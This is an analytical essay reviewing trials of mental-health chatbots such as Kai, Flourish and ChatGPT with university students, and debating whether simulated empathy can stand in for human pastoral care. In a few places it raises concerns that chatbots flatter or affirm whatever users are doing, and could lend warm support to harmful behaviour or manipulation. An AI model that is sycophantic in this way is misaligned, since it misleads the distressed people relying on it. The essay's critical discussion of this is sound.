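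The figures for the more anxious students are a partial answer. In the July paper, 92 Kai users began at or above the usual threshold of 10. After 12 weeks, 52 (56.5%) were below it, compared with 10.4% in group therapy and 7.3% on the waiting list. Three months later the figures were 50.9%, 20.6% and 14.5%. This measure counts a student who drops from 10 to 9 but not one who drops from 20 to 11. Even so, one-point drops are unlikely to account for most of a difference of nearly 50 percentage points.

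Only 7.3% of anxious students on the waiting list dropped below the cut-off in three months, which is again strangely low. Symptoms go up and down, so one would expect more of them to have done so. Among students on the waiting list who began above the cut-off for PTSD, 54.3% were below it 12 weeks later without any help. Whatever kept anxiety high in the comparison groups also made Kai's recovery rate look more impressive.

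### Dropout, supervision and ties to the company

Students kept using Kai for longer than people generally use wellbeing apps, with 83% still active in week 4, 72% in week 8 and 61% in week 12. On average they used it three days a week, for about 82 minutes in total.

About 36% of the 977 students did not complete the questionnaires at the three-month follow-up, in roughly equal proportions across the groups. Equal losses are less worrying than unequal ones, but they do not rule out bias, since disappointed students may have left one group and recovered ones another. The July paper lists as many students at 12 weeks as at the start, which would be remarkable in a trial of this size, although the students did receive course credit.

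People also supervised Kai. Software scanned the messages for signs of acute distress, and licensed clinicians reviewed the flagged conversations and could contact the student. Reichman University's *Therapy at your fingertips* describes a human support team on call around the clock. The researchers had excluded anyone who was acutely suicidal or psychotic, in therapy, or taking psychiatric medication. Baranwal (2026), in *Conversational AI platform provides Modest Mental Health Benefits in Students with Anxiety*, reports no serious adverse effects. The trial therefore supports using a supervised chatbot with mildly to moderately distressed students, but it can't establish how well a chatbot responds to a student in crisis.

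The lead author works for Kai.ai, and the university describes the study as a collaboration with the company. The registry lists the trial as self-funded. A research assistant with no ties to Kai.ai carried out the random assignment, which removes one opportunity for bias. The trial was registered on 12 May 2025, about a month after the start date given in the July paper. This delay probably did little harm, because no student could have finished the 12 weeks by then. But the registry also lists substance use as a primary outcome, while the April paper does not include it among its primary outcomes and the July paper does not mention it. Readers therefore cannot tell whether Kai failed to affect substance use or the researchers are saving the result for another publication.

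### The lonelier students gained more

The July paper's main question was who benefits most. Before the trial, students answered questions about loneliness, how much support they had from other people, and attachment, the psychological term for how a person approaches close relationships. People with anxious attachment worry about rejection and need a lot of reassurance, while those with avoidant attachment dislike depending on anyone.

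Loneliness made the largest difference to how much Kai helped. Kai reduced anxiety by 2.92 points for students high in loneliness and 1.14 points for those low in it. Its effect on wellbeing was also about twice as large for the lonelier students. Students with less support from others or with insecure attachment saw somewhat larger reductions in anxiety too. The registry lists this prediction, so the researchers made it before seeing the pattern.

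Lonely students in group therapy also had better results for anxiety than their less lonely peers, but their wellbeing improved less. A student who already feels left out might not do well in a room with 19 others. She may find it easier to type to a chatbot that always answers, so it could help her even when human support is available.

The loneliest students also wrote more to Kai, about 2,490 words a week compared with about 1,217 for the least lonely. Shoshani and colleagues found that students who sent more messages improved more, and that this statistically accounted for the link between loneliness and improvement. They rightly call the analysis exploratory, because students chose how much to write. Students who find a chatbot helpful are more likely to keep using it, so improvement may lead to more messages as well as result from them. To test whether messaging Kai causes improvement,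 researchers would have to randomly vary how much students could talk to it.

The study used loneliness to predict which students would benefit from Kai, but did not report whether their loneliness changed. A student could be calmer after 12 weeks without having more friends, so the results do not show that Kai made students less lonely.

### Feeling understood by Kai

Therapeutic alliance is the bond and shared sense of purpose between a client and a helper. In ordinary therapy, clients who report a stronger alliance tend to do better. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire, so they can ask chatbot users much the same questions.

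Students who used Kai rated it about as warm and competent as other students rated their human group therapists. Those who felt a stronger alliance with Kai sent more messages and had larger improvements in their symptoms. Shoshani attributes some of this to Kai keeping track of earlier conversations, recurring triggers and important events, so that students do not have to start from the beginning each time.

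Other research has found similar ratings. *Artificial intelligence in mental health care*, a review of earlier reviews, reports that users of conversational agents gave an average of about 3.4 out of 5 on a standard alliance questionnaire, and 3.8 on its bond questions. Both are close to the scores for CBT with a human therapist. *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent* (Darcy, Daniels and colleagues, 2021) examined the same question among adult users of the older chatbot Woebot, whose maker employed all five authors.

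These ratings are good evidence that people can feel understood by a chatbot, but weaker evidence that feeling understood is what helps them. According to the registry, the Kai researchers planned to collect the ratings at the end of the 12 weeks, when students already knew whether they felt better. Students whose anxiety has eased are likely to think well of whatever they were using. The comparison also favors Kai, which responded to each student individually, while the therapists divided their attention among 20.

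A strong bond could also keep students away from people. Dolan reports that Kai users became less likely to say they intended to seek traditional therapy. The researchers had predicted this, and it may be harmless, since a student who feels better needs therapy less. But it fits poorly with the idea that chatbots are a bridge to human help. It would be a bad outcome for the minority who stayed above the threshold for anxiety or depression, and the published average does not show whether they were among those who lost interest in therapy.

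### Flourish and students who are mostly well

Cachia and colleagues tested a gentler product on a broader group. In autumn 2024, they recruited 486 undergraduates at three American institutions, who did not have to be distressed to take part. They gave half the students Flourish, an app built around a wellbeing chatbot called Sunnie, and asked them to try to use it at least two days a week. The others carried on as before. Sunnie chats briefly with students about how they feel and then suggests an activity, such as writing in a journal, walking outdoors or paying someone a compliment.

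After six weeks, the students with Flourish reported more positive mood than the control group, by about a third of a standard deviation. They also reported a stronger sense of belonging and more resilience. Loneliness fell in both groups, as it tends to when students settle into a term, but it fell slightly faster among those with the app. Mindfulness and flourishing (a broad measure of how well life is going) held steady in the Flourish group but declined in the control group.

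Flourish had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety, stress or negative mood. Cachia and colleagues suggest this is because most of these students were well to begin with and because they used the app for only perhaps 5 to 20 minutes a week. Both explanations are plausible. A student who scores 3 out of 27 for depression, for example, has little room to improve. But Flourish still can't be cited as evidence that chatbots relieve distress, though people often mention it alongside Kai.

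Even the positive results are somewhat fragile. The researchers tested eight main outcomes and found statistically significant effects on six, with p-values between 0.020 and 0.047. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the app did nothing, and researchers conventionally accept anything under 0.05. With eight tests, the strictest common correction lowers that limit to about 0.006, which none of the six results would meet. Six results in the same direction are still hard to attribute to chance, although the outcomes overlap, since a cheerful student is likely to report more belonging and resilience too.

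As in the Kai trial, the control group received nothing, so some of the benefit may come from taking part in something supportive and knowing what the researchers hoped to find, as Cachia and colleagues acknowledge. A better comparison would be an app with the same reminders and activities but no chatbot, which would show whether conversation adds anything. When students described the app in their own words, 22% credited the chatbot with a benefit and 8% credited the activities.

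The students reported their own usage, copying the figures from a log in the app. The paper gives an average of 3.49 days a week, but its fortnightly totals work out at about 2.6. Only 43% of the students met the two-day minimum throughout. Two of the six authors work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and a third advises it and owns shares. The other three, who ran recruitment and data collection, had no such ties. The team has published its data and code so others can check the analysis.

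### Smaller and shorter studies

In *Generative AI–Powered Mental Wellness Chatbot for College Student Mental Wellness*, Reyes-Portillo, So and colleagues (2025) gave 50 students at a public university in New Jersey access to the chatbot Wayhaven for a week. Users choose a coach with a particular background and personality, and the chatbot has information about services and clubs on their campus. The average anxiety score fell from 14.00 to 9.76, a far larger drop than in the Kai trial.

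The study had no control group, however, and the researchers had picked students with raised anxiety or depression, whose scores would probably have fallen anyway. Nine of the 50 did not complete the final survey. The authors, who included company staff, acknowledge that they can't attribute the improvement to Wayhaven. The students' opinions of it after a week may be more useful. Although 68% would recommend it to a friend with similar concerns, only 34% would choose it over other resources such as the counselling centre, and 51% would not.

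Counsellors at a university offered Safespace, a chatbot from a Swiss company with ties to the research team, to 100 students whom they did not consider to be at high risk. Of these, 47 accepted, 42 completed the first survey and 20 used the chatbot enough for the researchers to analyse. Pinna, Galletta and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Student Mental Health With the Safespace Generative AI Chatbot*, found that use peaked late at night and early in the morning, when friends and staff are hard to reach. Some students valued it for reflecting between counselling sessions. Supporters of the view would predict this pattern, but it comes from only 20 people. The other 80 students could have had the chatbot at any hour, but they hardly used it or never started.

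Before language models, the standard reference was Woebot, a scripted chatbot. Its first trial, *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017), assigned 70 students to either two weeks of Woebot or an e-book about depression. Depression fell 0.44 standard deviations more in the Woebot group, while anxiety did not differ between the groups. The control group at least had something to read, but the trial was small and one author worked for the company behind Woebot.

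Woebot's results follow the more common pattern. *Artificial intelligence in mental health care* cites an analysis of many trials in which conversational agents had a moderate to large effect on depression but little or none on anxiety. The Kai trial, however, found its clearest symptom benefit in anxiety. Constant availability might explain this, as Shoshani believes, because anxiety often builds within minutes. The unexplained rise in the comparison groups might also account for it, and only another trial in calmer circumstances would distinguish between the two explanations.

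These studies are all short compared with a degree. Kai's three-month follow-up is the longest, and the comparison was still fair at that point because the waiting-list group had not yet been given access to Kai. Most of the difference between the groups remained, with Kai users' anxiety 2.01 points lower after adjusting for each student's starting level. It is harder to predict how three years of using a chatbot would affect a student's habits.

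### Whether the results carry over to ChatGPT

Most students who seek comfort from a chatbot use ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot, rather than purpose-built ones like Kai or Flourish. Researchers have to compare the two kinds directly to know whether the difference matters.

Kuta (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, compares people who used one of two chatbots with people who used neither. The 147 participants were English-speaking adults with an average age of 38, not students, and were recruited online, partly through an app from ChatMind's parent company. For three weeks, 44 of them had structured sessions with ChatMind, a chatbot that helps users find small steps towards solving a problem. Another 60 talked to ChatGPT three times a week about whatever was bothering them, and 43 did neither.

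Compared with no chatbot, ChatMind reduced depression on the PHQ-9 by 0.47 of a standard deviation and ChatGPT by 0.44. Neither had a significant effect on anxiety, wellbeing or a second depression scale. ChatMind was no better than ChatGPT on any measure. This is encouraging for people who already use ChatGPT, but the trial was too small to show that the two are equally good and could easily have missed a moderate difference. Participants also found ChatMind, the structured version, harder to stick to, with 39% completing all their sessions, against 62% of those using ChatGPT.

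*GenAI-DBT* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a pilot study, gave 45 undergraduates 30 days of mindfulness training in one of three forms: web pages, the same pages with a general-purpose chatbot, or the same pages with a chatbot that coached them through realistic situations. Changes in mindfulness and emotional control did not differ between the groups. But students with the coaching chatbot kept up the practice in 71% of weeks, compared with 53% for the web pages alone and 42% for the general-purpose chatbot. With about 15 students in each group, these gaps could be due to chance, but adding a general-purpose chatbot to the pages did not visibly help.

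Some specialists think even purpose-built products are still unproven. An expert quoted in the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* expects clinically validated chatbots in future but says none exist yet, and objects that current ones affirm whatever a person is already doing. The Kai trial weakens the claim that none exist, at least for mild to moderate anxiety, though one trial led by the company's own psychologist would not satisfy most regulators. The objection about affirming users applies more strongly to general-purpose chatbots, which have no treatment plan to steer them away from agreeing.

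Neither Kuta nor Ye and colleagues tested how students usually use chatbots. Their participants had a schedule and knew that researchers would check on them. A student who opens ChatGPT after a bad phone call with her parents has no schedule and may return every night for a week, then not for months. Unlike every Kai user, she also has no clinician reading the messages that the software flags as worrying.

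## The view that simulated empathy is not care

Students in the Kai trial rated a chatbot about as warm as other students rated their human therapists. People who think that simulated empathy is not care can accept that result. They argue that a student can feel understood when nobody has understood her, and that pastoral care requires someone who does understand. They disagree about what a chatbot lacks. Some say it has no feelings, some that it gives up nothing by attending to a student, and some that it cannot take responsibility for her. The claim about responsibility is the hardest to answer.

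### The three parts of empathy

Psychologists commonly divide empathy into three parts. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* (Rubin, Arnon and colleagues, 2024) calls them cognitive, emotional and motivational. Cognitive empathy is working out what someone feels. Emotional empathy, also called affective empathy, is sharing some of that feeling while remembering that it is the other person's. Motivational empathy is concern for the person's welfare and readiness to act on that concern.

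A tutor might show all three towards the student who failed her exam. He works out that she is ashamed rather than lazy, winces because he remembers failing one himself, and sets aside an hour to help her plan the resit. The three can also occur separately. A skilled fraudster reads people well but has no concern for their welfare, and a kind flatmate may want very much to help but mistake fear for anger.

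A chatbot's text can display all three. It can tell the student that she sounds ashamed, that her news is painful to hear, and that it is there for her. For cognitive empathy, the display is most of what she needs. If the reply names a feeling she had been unable to name, she has learned something, and what produced the sentence matters little. Rubin and colleagues expect software to recognise emotions about as well as people do, or better.

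The other two parts are different because the value of a statement of shared pain or concern depends on the feeling or intention behind it. A student whose flatmate says "I'm here for you" can expect her to open the door at midnight, but the same words from a chatbot mean only that the app will be available. People seem to be aware of the difference. Harvard D3, a Harvard research institute, describes experiments in which people rated cognitive empathy about the same from either source but valued the other two parts more when they believed a person had written the message.

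*Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, from the Association for Psychological Science, recommends asking which aspects of empathy AI can reproduce and which remain human, such as physical presence and shared vulnerability. Both examples belong to a relationship rather than happening inside one person's head.

### What a relationship adds

Relational empathy is understanding and concern within a relationship between people who can affect, remember and answer to each other. In such a relationship, each person recognises the other. One of the chaplains whom Wester and colleagues interviewed imagined how he would listen to a grieving student, saying very little. The student would look up, see from the chaplain's face that the story was painful to hear, and know that it had affected him. The chaplain would also be giving the student an hour he could have spent on something else. He too has lost people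 or will lose them, so the student would be talking to someone exposed to the same kind of trouble.

Chatbots are already good at remembering what students tell them. Piotrowska (2025), in *Universities must respond to students’ emotional reliance on AI*, describes a research student who felt that ChatGPT understood him better than his therapist did, because it remembered him and his stories better. He may well have been right about the details. But a tutor can also remember what he witnessed himself. If he heard a student give a good presentation in October, before her difficulties began, he can remind her of it when she decides that she has never been any good. A chatbot could do so only if she had thought to mention it.

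People in a relationship also answer for what they say. If the tutor gives her bad advice about the resit, he will have to face her the following week, and she can complain to him or about him. One chaplain in the study by Wester and colleagues thought the main problem with chatbots was that they can give any information at all without taking responsibility for it.

Human helpers have these features to different degrees. A flatmate shares much of the student's daily life but has no formal duty to her. A volunteer on a night-time listening line has a duty during the call but may never learn what happened to the student afterwards. Some human support therefore has rather little relational empathy, which matters when comparing people with machines.

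### The "compassion illusion"

*The compassion illusion* (Ajeesh K. G. and Joseph, 2025) argues that a chatbot can imitate the expression of empathy but not the experience. In the paper's account, real empathy requires someone to turn towards another person's pain and be willing to take part in it, and real compassion brings an obligation to respond. A chatbot only matches signs of distress to suitable replies, and it owes the person nothing afterwards. The paper calls it the compassion illusion when people mistake having their emotions recognised for having them shared.

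They accept that the comfort is real, but they worry that people will get used to an endlessly patient, affirming listener and then find ordinary friends disappointing. This is plausible, though their article is an opinion piece and doesn't test the prediction.

In *Processed Empathy*, O'Driscoll and Dechant (2026) argue that living things care because they can be hurt and can die, so a system that cannot die cannot care. They borrow an analogy with a computer simulation of a rainstorm, which can get the humidity and pressure exactly right without making anything wet. Likewise, a chatbot can process the information that a student is sad without feeling sad.

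The rainstorm analogy works only if caring, like getting wet, is something a simulation can't produce. A simulated calculator really does add, and philosophers disagree about whether emotions are more like the rain or the addition. The analogy therefore illustrates the view but can't prove it. A university has to decide what to offer its students without waiting for philosophers to settle the question.

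The view doesn't need to settle whether chatbots have feelings, because its premise about obligation holds either way. *Why care resists coding*, which is about medicine, observes that AI systems as currently built have no role in the clinical relationship that would make them answerable for what they do. Even if a chatbot had feelings, nobody could hold it to account for failing to follow up on a conversation with a student.

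### Chaplains on presence, and Rogers on genuineness

In AI and Faith's *Can a Chatbot Be Present?*, the chaplain David Fleenor distinguishes between settling, comforting and accompanying someone. He describes a woman whose husband had just died. She stood rigid in a corner of the hospital room, unable to speak. A chaplain came, said nothing and stayed a few feet away. After a long time, the woman crossed the room, put her head on the chaplain's shoulder and cried.

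Fleenor thinks a machine may one day calm someone in distress and may already offer some comfort, but he distinguishes this from accompanying them. He draws on the Jewish philosopher Martin Buber's contrast between I-It and I-Thou relations. In an I-It relation, a person treats the other as an object to observe or manage, while in an I-Thou relation, they meet the other as a whole person and hold nothing back. Fleenor argues that accompaniment is an I-Thou relation between people who share a condition, in that both can lose someone and both will die. A chatbot does not share that condition, so it cannot accompany anyone, however good its words are.

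He also anticipates the objection that only the woman's relief matters. He replies that a machine's "me too" about grief is untrue, and that comfort based on an untruth is a different kind of comfort. This is a good reason for developers not to let chatbots claim experiences they have not had, but it does not apply to every comforting sentence. For example, a chatbot can truthfully tell a student that many people feel ashamed after failing an exam.

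The Nordic university chaplains came to similar conclusions about students. One imagined reading a student a chatbot's answer to their question about the meaning of life. He thought the answer was correct but would disappoint the student, because hearing from someone who has struggled with the question is "a meeting between two lives". Others described helping students carry a worry without solving it for them, and said that healing can happen in silence. *Artificial Pastoral Care* (2023), an article in Christian ethics, likewise argues that carers should embrace being finite humans. It rules out artificial care, but not care in which AI assists a person.

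The chaplains' views are limited as evidence about chatbots. They had little experience with ChatGPT and spent only about five minutes on each chatbot they built, and the researchers did not ask students what they thought. One chaplain admitted that she sometimes forgot she was writing to a machine. Another had met students who had already talked to Snapchat's chatbot and seemed to have found it somewhat helpful, but still wanted to see a person. This suggests that the chatbot was not enough for those students, but students who were satisfied with it would have had no reason to book an appointment with her.

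In 1957 Carl Rogers, the American psychologist who founded person-centred therapy, made the testable claim that people change for the better in a relationship with a helper who accepts them, understands them and is genuine, provided they notice the acceptance and understanding at least a little. By genuine he meant that what helpers show matches what they feel. Rogers thought that good friendships meet these conditions for moments at a time, so his theory covers pastoral care as well as therapy. According to Rubin and colleagues, he described therapy as a process in which both people take part emotionally. If he was right that genuineness is necessary, a system with no known feelings cannot provide this kind of help.

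The Kai trial counts somewhat against Rogers, since its users did better on anxiety even though no genuine helper wrote the replies. This suggests that genuineness is probably not necessary for relief from anxiety over 12 weeks. But Rogers was trying to explain lasting changes in personality, and Kai's exercises might work just as well from a book.

### Perry on empathy as a costly choice

The psychologist Anat Perry of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem has developed an argument that depends less on what a helper feels. She gave its conclusion in the title of *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023), and Rubin and colleagues, of whom she is one, set out the reasoning:

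1. Empathy costs people time, thought and emotional effort, and they have a limited supply of each.
2. They therefore ration it, and give more of it to those who are close to them.
3. When someone chooses to give it, the recipient learns that she matters to that person.
4. A chatbot's reply costs it nothing, and anyone else would get the same enthusiasm.
5. So the reply cannot show the recipient that she matters.

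The Justice's *Psychology department colloquium* (2026) reports a lecture in which Perry said that people value one another's empathy partly because it comes from biological beings with finite energy. Fleenor makes the same point with an anecdote. When he asked a hospice patient why she still let the chaplain in after turning almost everyone else away, she said, "Because you don't have to."

A little probability shows how this works. Suppose the student thinks there is a 30% chance that her tutor really cares how she is. A tutor who cares would stay behind for half an hour to talk to her 60% of the time, and one who doesn't would do so 10% of the time (the numbers are invented). If he stays, the chance that he cares rises to

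0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.72.

A chatbot answers a student kindly every time, whether or not anyone cares about her. Because the chance of a kind answer is 100% in both cases, getting one should leave her estimate that someone cares at 30%. Human kindness that takes no effort also gives her little evidence, as when the university emails all 20,000 students to say it hopes they are looking after themselves.

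*Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) argues that empathy leads people to expect future closeness and commitment from the person who gives it, and that it becomes a weaker signal when it takes little effort or is automated. In a 2026 conference talk, *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI*, Perry reported experiments in which the effort people believed a human had made strongly predicted how much empathy and support they perceived.

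This convincingly explains why an hour of a tutor's time can mean so much, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of help. A chatbot may be able to calm a student who can't sleep, and she may need that more than evidence that she matters to someone.

Perry's argument leaves out a drawback of the time and effort that human empathy takes. People in the Cibyl study did not want to burden others, so the effort that makes a tutor's hour valuable also makes students reluctant to ask for it. Even *Empathic AI Will Undermine Human Kindness*, a paper critical of the technology, concedes that asking people for empathy is often an imposition, and that they often respond with unwelcome advice. Students can use a chatbot without imposing on anyone, but its replies lack the signal of care that a tutor's effort gives.

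### Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather on obstacles in principle

Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021) argue in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI* that empathic AI in medical care is either impossible or unethical. They start from research showing that patients disclose more to a doctor who seems attuned to them, are more likely to follow treatment if they trust that the doctor is worried too, and cope better with a cancer diagnosis when they feel accompanied. They argue that these benefits depend on the patient's sense that someone is paying attention to her in particular and wants to help. They conclude that AI cannot be empathic because it has no intention to help and so can meet her need only by accident.

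Unlike O'Driscoll and Dechant, they do not base this view on a lack of inner sensations. They say a doctor does not need to have any special feeling, as long as she closely follows how the patient's emotions change.

The weakest step in this argument is the claim that a chatbot's comforting replies are accidental. Developers train chatbots to give replies that people prefer, so the comfort is a result of design. Similarly, a smoke alarm goes off in a fire because its makers designed it to respond to smoke, even though it has no wish to save anyone. Sycophancy is a better objection, because developers may be training chatbots to please people rather than help them.

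Montemayor and colleagues begin their ethical argument by supposing that the imitation works. If a patient believes the empathy is real, someone is deceiving her. She may still benefit if she knows it is simulated, and the researchers are happy for people to use AI as a "smart journal" that helps them reflect on their feelings. But they object to calling this empathy. Health systems are short of money, and the label could make it easier to replace staff and lead patients gradually to expect less from people.

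This applies directly to universities and does not depend on any theory of mind. A university with too few advisers could buy a chatbot, call it pastoral support and report that every student has access to it day and night. Fleenor mentions a research project for trauma nurses that planned to use chaplain avatars in place of human chaplains, and stopped only after chaplains objected. This is a single case, but it shows that people who run services have considered such replacements.

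### The defence of empathic AI

The best-known reply is *In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024), by three psychologists and a philosopher who had previously disagreed about empathy. They leave aside whether AI can really be empathic and look at how its expressions of empathy affect the people who receive them. They point out that human empathy has serious faults. It is tiring, so people avoid it, especially with strangers. People also feel more empathy for members of their own ethnic or religious group, and they will break rules of fairness to help someone they feel for.

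All this is easy to find in a university. The twelfth student to see a tutor on a Friday may get less empathy than the first. Students may find a tutor easier to talk to if their background resembles his, and quiet students may get no empathy at all. When Inzlicht and colleagues tried ChatGPT, it expressed sympathy for strangers without flagging over time, treated groups alike and declined to favour people unfairly.

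These were their own informal tests, and consistent sympathy in a few conversations does not establish that a chatbot is free of bias. They also acknowledge risks. People may want to feel singled out, as Perry argues. People may also get used to tireless sympathy and resent human sympathy, become open to manipulation, or receive warm support for treating others badly.

They also raise the risk that people will leave comforting others to AI. *Go Cry to Gpt*, a conference poster by Shastry and Gray (2026), reports four studies that support this. Seeing AI as capable of empathy made people more willing to leave the comforting to ChatGPT, and in experiments they also spent less time comforting others. The student's flatmates might therefore comfort her a little less, even if she never uses a chatbot herself.

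A second reply is that professional warmth is also partly a performance. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* argues that people who dismiss AI because it cannot feel hold it to a stricter standard than health care applies to its staff, who usually count as empathic if they understand a patient's feelings and communicate that understanding. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*, a review of 101 articles, 29 of which raised empathy or the lack of a human touch, notes that not all professionals are good at sensing what is wrong with a patient either. Fleenor partly agrees, since a chaplain near the end of a hard day has to make an effort to sound calm. He cites a study in which patients credited that effort, not the chaplain's mere presence, with reassuring them.

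This reply largely defeats the claim that care requires the helper to share the feeling at that moment. A tired tutor might tell a student he is sorry while half thinking about his train, then ring the wellbeing service and check on her the following Monday. Most people would say he took care of her. A colleague who was moved almost to tears but forgot to ring would have done less for her.

But the reply doesn't answer the claim about responsibility. Even if the tutor's warmth is partly an act, he is a named person doing a job, and he has made a promise that the student can hold him to.

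### A different good, not a worthless one

Nearly everyone who defends this view accepts that comfort from a chatbot has some value. Ajeesh K. G. and Joseph call it real, Fleenor grants that it may help at three in the morning, and Montemayor and colleagues see value in the smart journal. Their arguments show that simulated empathy lacks something, but it can still be useful. Wenger, Cameron and Orlandi reach a similar position. They reject the idea that either human or AI empathy is simply superior, and suggest weighing what each can offer in a particular situation.

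How much a chatbot's lack of care matters depends on what the student wants. Rubin and colleagues suggest that people come to therapy for practical tools and for human connection, and that either need can be strong or weak in any one person. A chatbot may give a student everything she needs if she wants to know how to tell her parents about the exam, but if she wants to know whether anyone would notice if she left university, she needs to hear from a person who would notice.

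Fleenor concedes that a satisfaction survey does not capture the difference between comfort and accompaniment. This is a warning, but also a weakness in the argument, because a university can hardly plan around a loss that nobody can detect. Researchers should be able to detect some of the loss, however, by asking whether a student has someone she would ring in a crisis, or how many days she could be absent before anyone contacted her. The GAD-7 and PHQ-9 measure neither, so good results on those questionnaires don't settle whether a chatbot can replace pastoral care.

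### Phelan on what chatbot use reveals about universities

Phelan, a senior tutor at Nottingham, focuses more on why students turn to chatbots than on what chatbots lack. He argues that campus life used to supply friendship and everyday support, and services helped those who needed more. Now campus life provides less of this and the services cannot keep up, so students seek support elsewhere, increasingly from chatbots. He concludes that their reliance on chatbots reflects student loneliness and gaps in what universities provide, and that universities should fill those gaps with people. In his later article for HEPI, he blames online learning, recorded lectures, anonymous mass teaching and the disappearance of places to spend time together.

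Piotrowska agrees that something has gone wrong when a student feels remembered by a machine and overlooked by people. The University of Leicester's *AI is beating doctors at empathy* makes the same argument about medicine, attributing AI's apparent advantage to systems that stop doctors behaving like human beings.

Phelan's account fits some students in the surveys, such as those who had nowhere else to turn, but not those who use chatbots for everything. A student with close friends and an attentive tutor may still ask ChatGPT about a row with her mother because it is already open on her laptop. HEPI's *AI, assessment and belonging* (2026) lists confidence, convenience and curiosity, alongside isolation, as possible reasons for using chatbots. Students also do not seem to be giving up on staff, since the share of people in the Cibyl surveys who confided in teachers has risen.

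Bay (2026), in *When AI Becomes a Student's Confidant*, describes research by The Rithm Project that suggests young people will confide in AI they don't trust if they think it less risky than confiding in a person. If so, a university could double its appointments and still lose these students to chatbots. A better experience the first time they tell someone might help.

Phelan is probably right that many students need more human contact than they get, and would even if chatbots did not exist. But the number of students using chatbots is a poor measure of how badly a university is failing its students. To find out how much chatbot use comes from gaps in support, a university could give some tutors more time for their students and see whether those students used chatbots less.

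### "I'm fine, just behind on everything"

Suppose the student who failed her exam sends this sentence to both a chatbot and her tutor.

A good chatbot may well detect the mismatch between the student's "fine" and "everything" and ask what "everything" includes. It can help her list her deadlines, choose which essay to start and draft an email asking for an extension. It can also tell her that many people fall behind after a bad result and give her the address of the wellbeing service, all within a minute. Times Higher Education's *AI should support student services not impersonate them* acknowledges that such tools can feel like an easy first step for students who are not sure that their concern is "serious enough", and such a student might well begin by saying that she is fine.

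But if she answers that the essays are the only problem, the chatbot has little evidence otherwise. She ends the evening with a sensible plan and may feel better, but she has not told anyone that she sleeps four hours a night.

Her tutor knows that she has missed three weeks of seminars and no longer sits with her friends, and that her emails, once chatty, are now one line long. To him the sentence looks like a hint. Montemayor and colleagues describe patients who mention anxiously that a headache keeps coming back, and who say more only if the doctor responds to the anxiety. So the tutor writes that he has missed her in class and would like to see her on Thursday.

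When she comes, he can leave a silence and see how she responds. One of the Nordic chaplains treats what a student avoids saying as just as important as what she says. If she repeats that she is fine, he can tell her gently that three weeks away is not like her. He can help arrange the extension and look for her in the seminar the next week. If she isn't there, it is his job to act.

All this assumes that the tutor knows her. A tutor who has sixty students and sees each of them twice a year might reply that she should get in touch if she needs anything. The chatbot's answer would be better, and a university that relies on such a tutor cannot claim that its pastoral care offers much relational empathy.

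She may also prefer the chatbot because it can't see that she has been away. If she is only behind on her essays, her absence is largely her own business, and a tutor who presses too hard may teach her to hide things better. But if she is becoming ill, the same privacy can keep anyone from finding out.

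## Does comfort work as well when the student knows it comes from a machine?

Suppose someone messages the student who failed her exam to say that anyone would feel ashamed after a result like that, and that one bad exam does not mean she is at the wrong university. Supporters of chatbots assume that relief counts whatever produced it. If they are right, the message should help her just as much when it comes from a chatbot. Perry argues that people value empathy because somebody has chosen to make an effort for them. If so, the message should help her less once she learns that a chatbot wrote it. Researchers can test these predictions by giving everyone the same message, but telling some people that a human wrote it and others that a chatbot did.

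### Separating the words from the sender

In the fullest version of the experiment, people describe a problem and receive a supportive reply. The researchers vary who wrote the reply and, separately, who they say wrote it. This produces four groups, whose average ratings for feeling heard on a seven-point scale might look like this (the numbers are invented).

| | Label: a person | Label: an AI |
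|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| An AI wrote it | 5.6 | 5.1 |

Here the AI's wording adds 0.6 points and the AI label takes away 0.5. With accurate labels, the person scores 5.0 and the AI 5.1, nearly a tie. A study that hid the labels would make AI look better at comforting people, while one that only swapped the labels would make people look better.

A student who opens ChatGPT knows she is talking to a machine, so the results with accurate labels are the closest to her situation. The other comparisons help explain those results.

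### Without labels, readers prefer the AI's replies

Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, showed adults short accounts of good and bad experiences, each with one reply from a person and one from ChatGPT. In the first of their four experiments, 54 readers who did not know which replies were the AI's rated them 4.08 out of 5 for compassion and the human ones 3.50, a gap of 0.73 standard deviations. The researchers had chosen the best five of ten human writers for the comparison.

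In a later experiment, trained volunteers from a Canadian crisis line wrote the human replies. The AI's replies scored 0.83 points higher on the same scale, and readers preferred them 74% of the time. The gap in scores was larger for replies about bad experiences than for replies about good ones.

The comparison probably makes the AI look somewhat better than it is. Crisis volunteers usually work by telephone, where they can use tone and silence, and readers found their written replies no more compassionate than those of the selected members of the public. The readers were also judging comfort meant for someone else. But a similar result appeared with a different set of stories. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), 431 people read replies to cases of verbal harassment and rated the AI's higher on perspective-taking and emotional validation.

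The psychologist Mark Thornton, interviewed by APS, compares a chatbot's empathetic replies to the average of a crowd's guesses. A model trained on the words of millions of people averages out the clumsy remarks any one of them might make. In his view, readers who admire these replies are admiring a synthesis of human empathy.

### What the label takes away

When Ovsyannikova and colleagues told readers who had written each reply, the AI's lead fell from 0.83 to 0.38 points over the crisis volunteers and from 0.65 to 0.27 over the selected members of the public. Knowing the source removed more than half of the lead in both experiments, but readers still rated the AI higher.

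People may care more about who sent a reply when it concerns their own problem. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) used the full design with recipients who had described their own difficult situations. The AI's replies made them feel more heard than human replies did, but believing that a reply came from AI made them feel less heard. Ovsyannikova and colleagues note that when the labels were honest, recipients felt equally heard by AI and humans, much as in the invented table.

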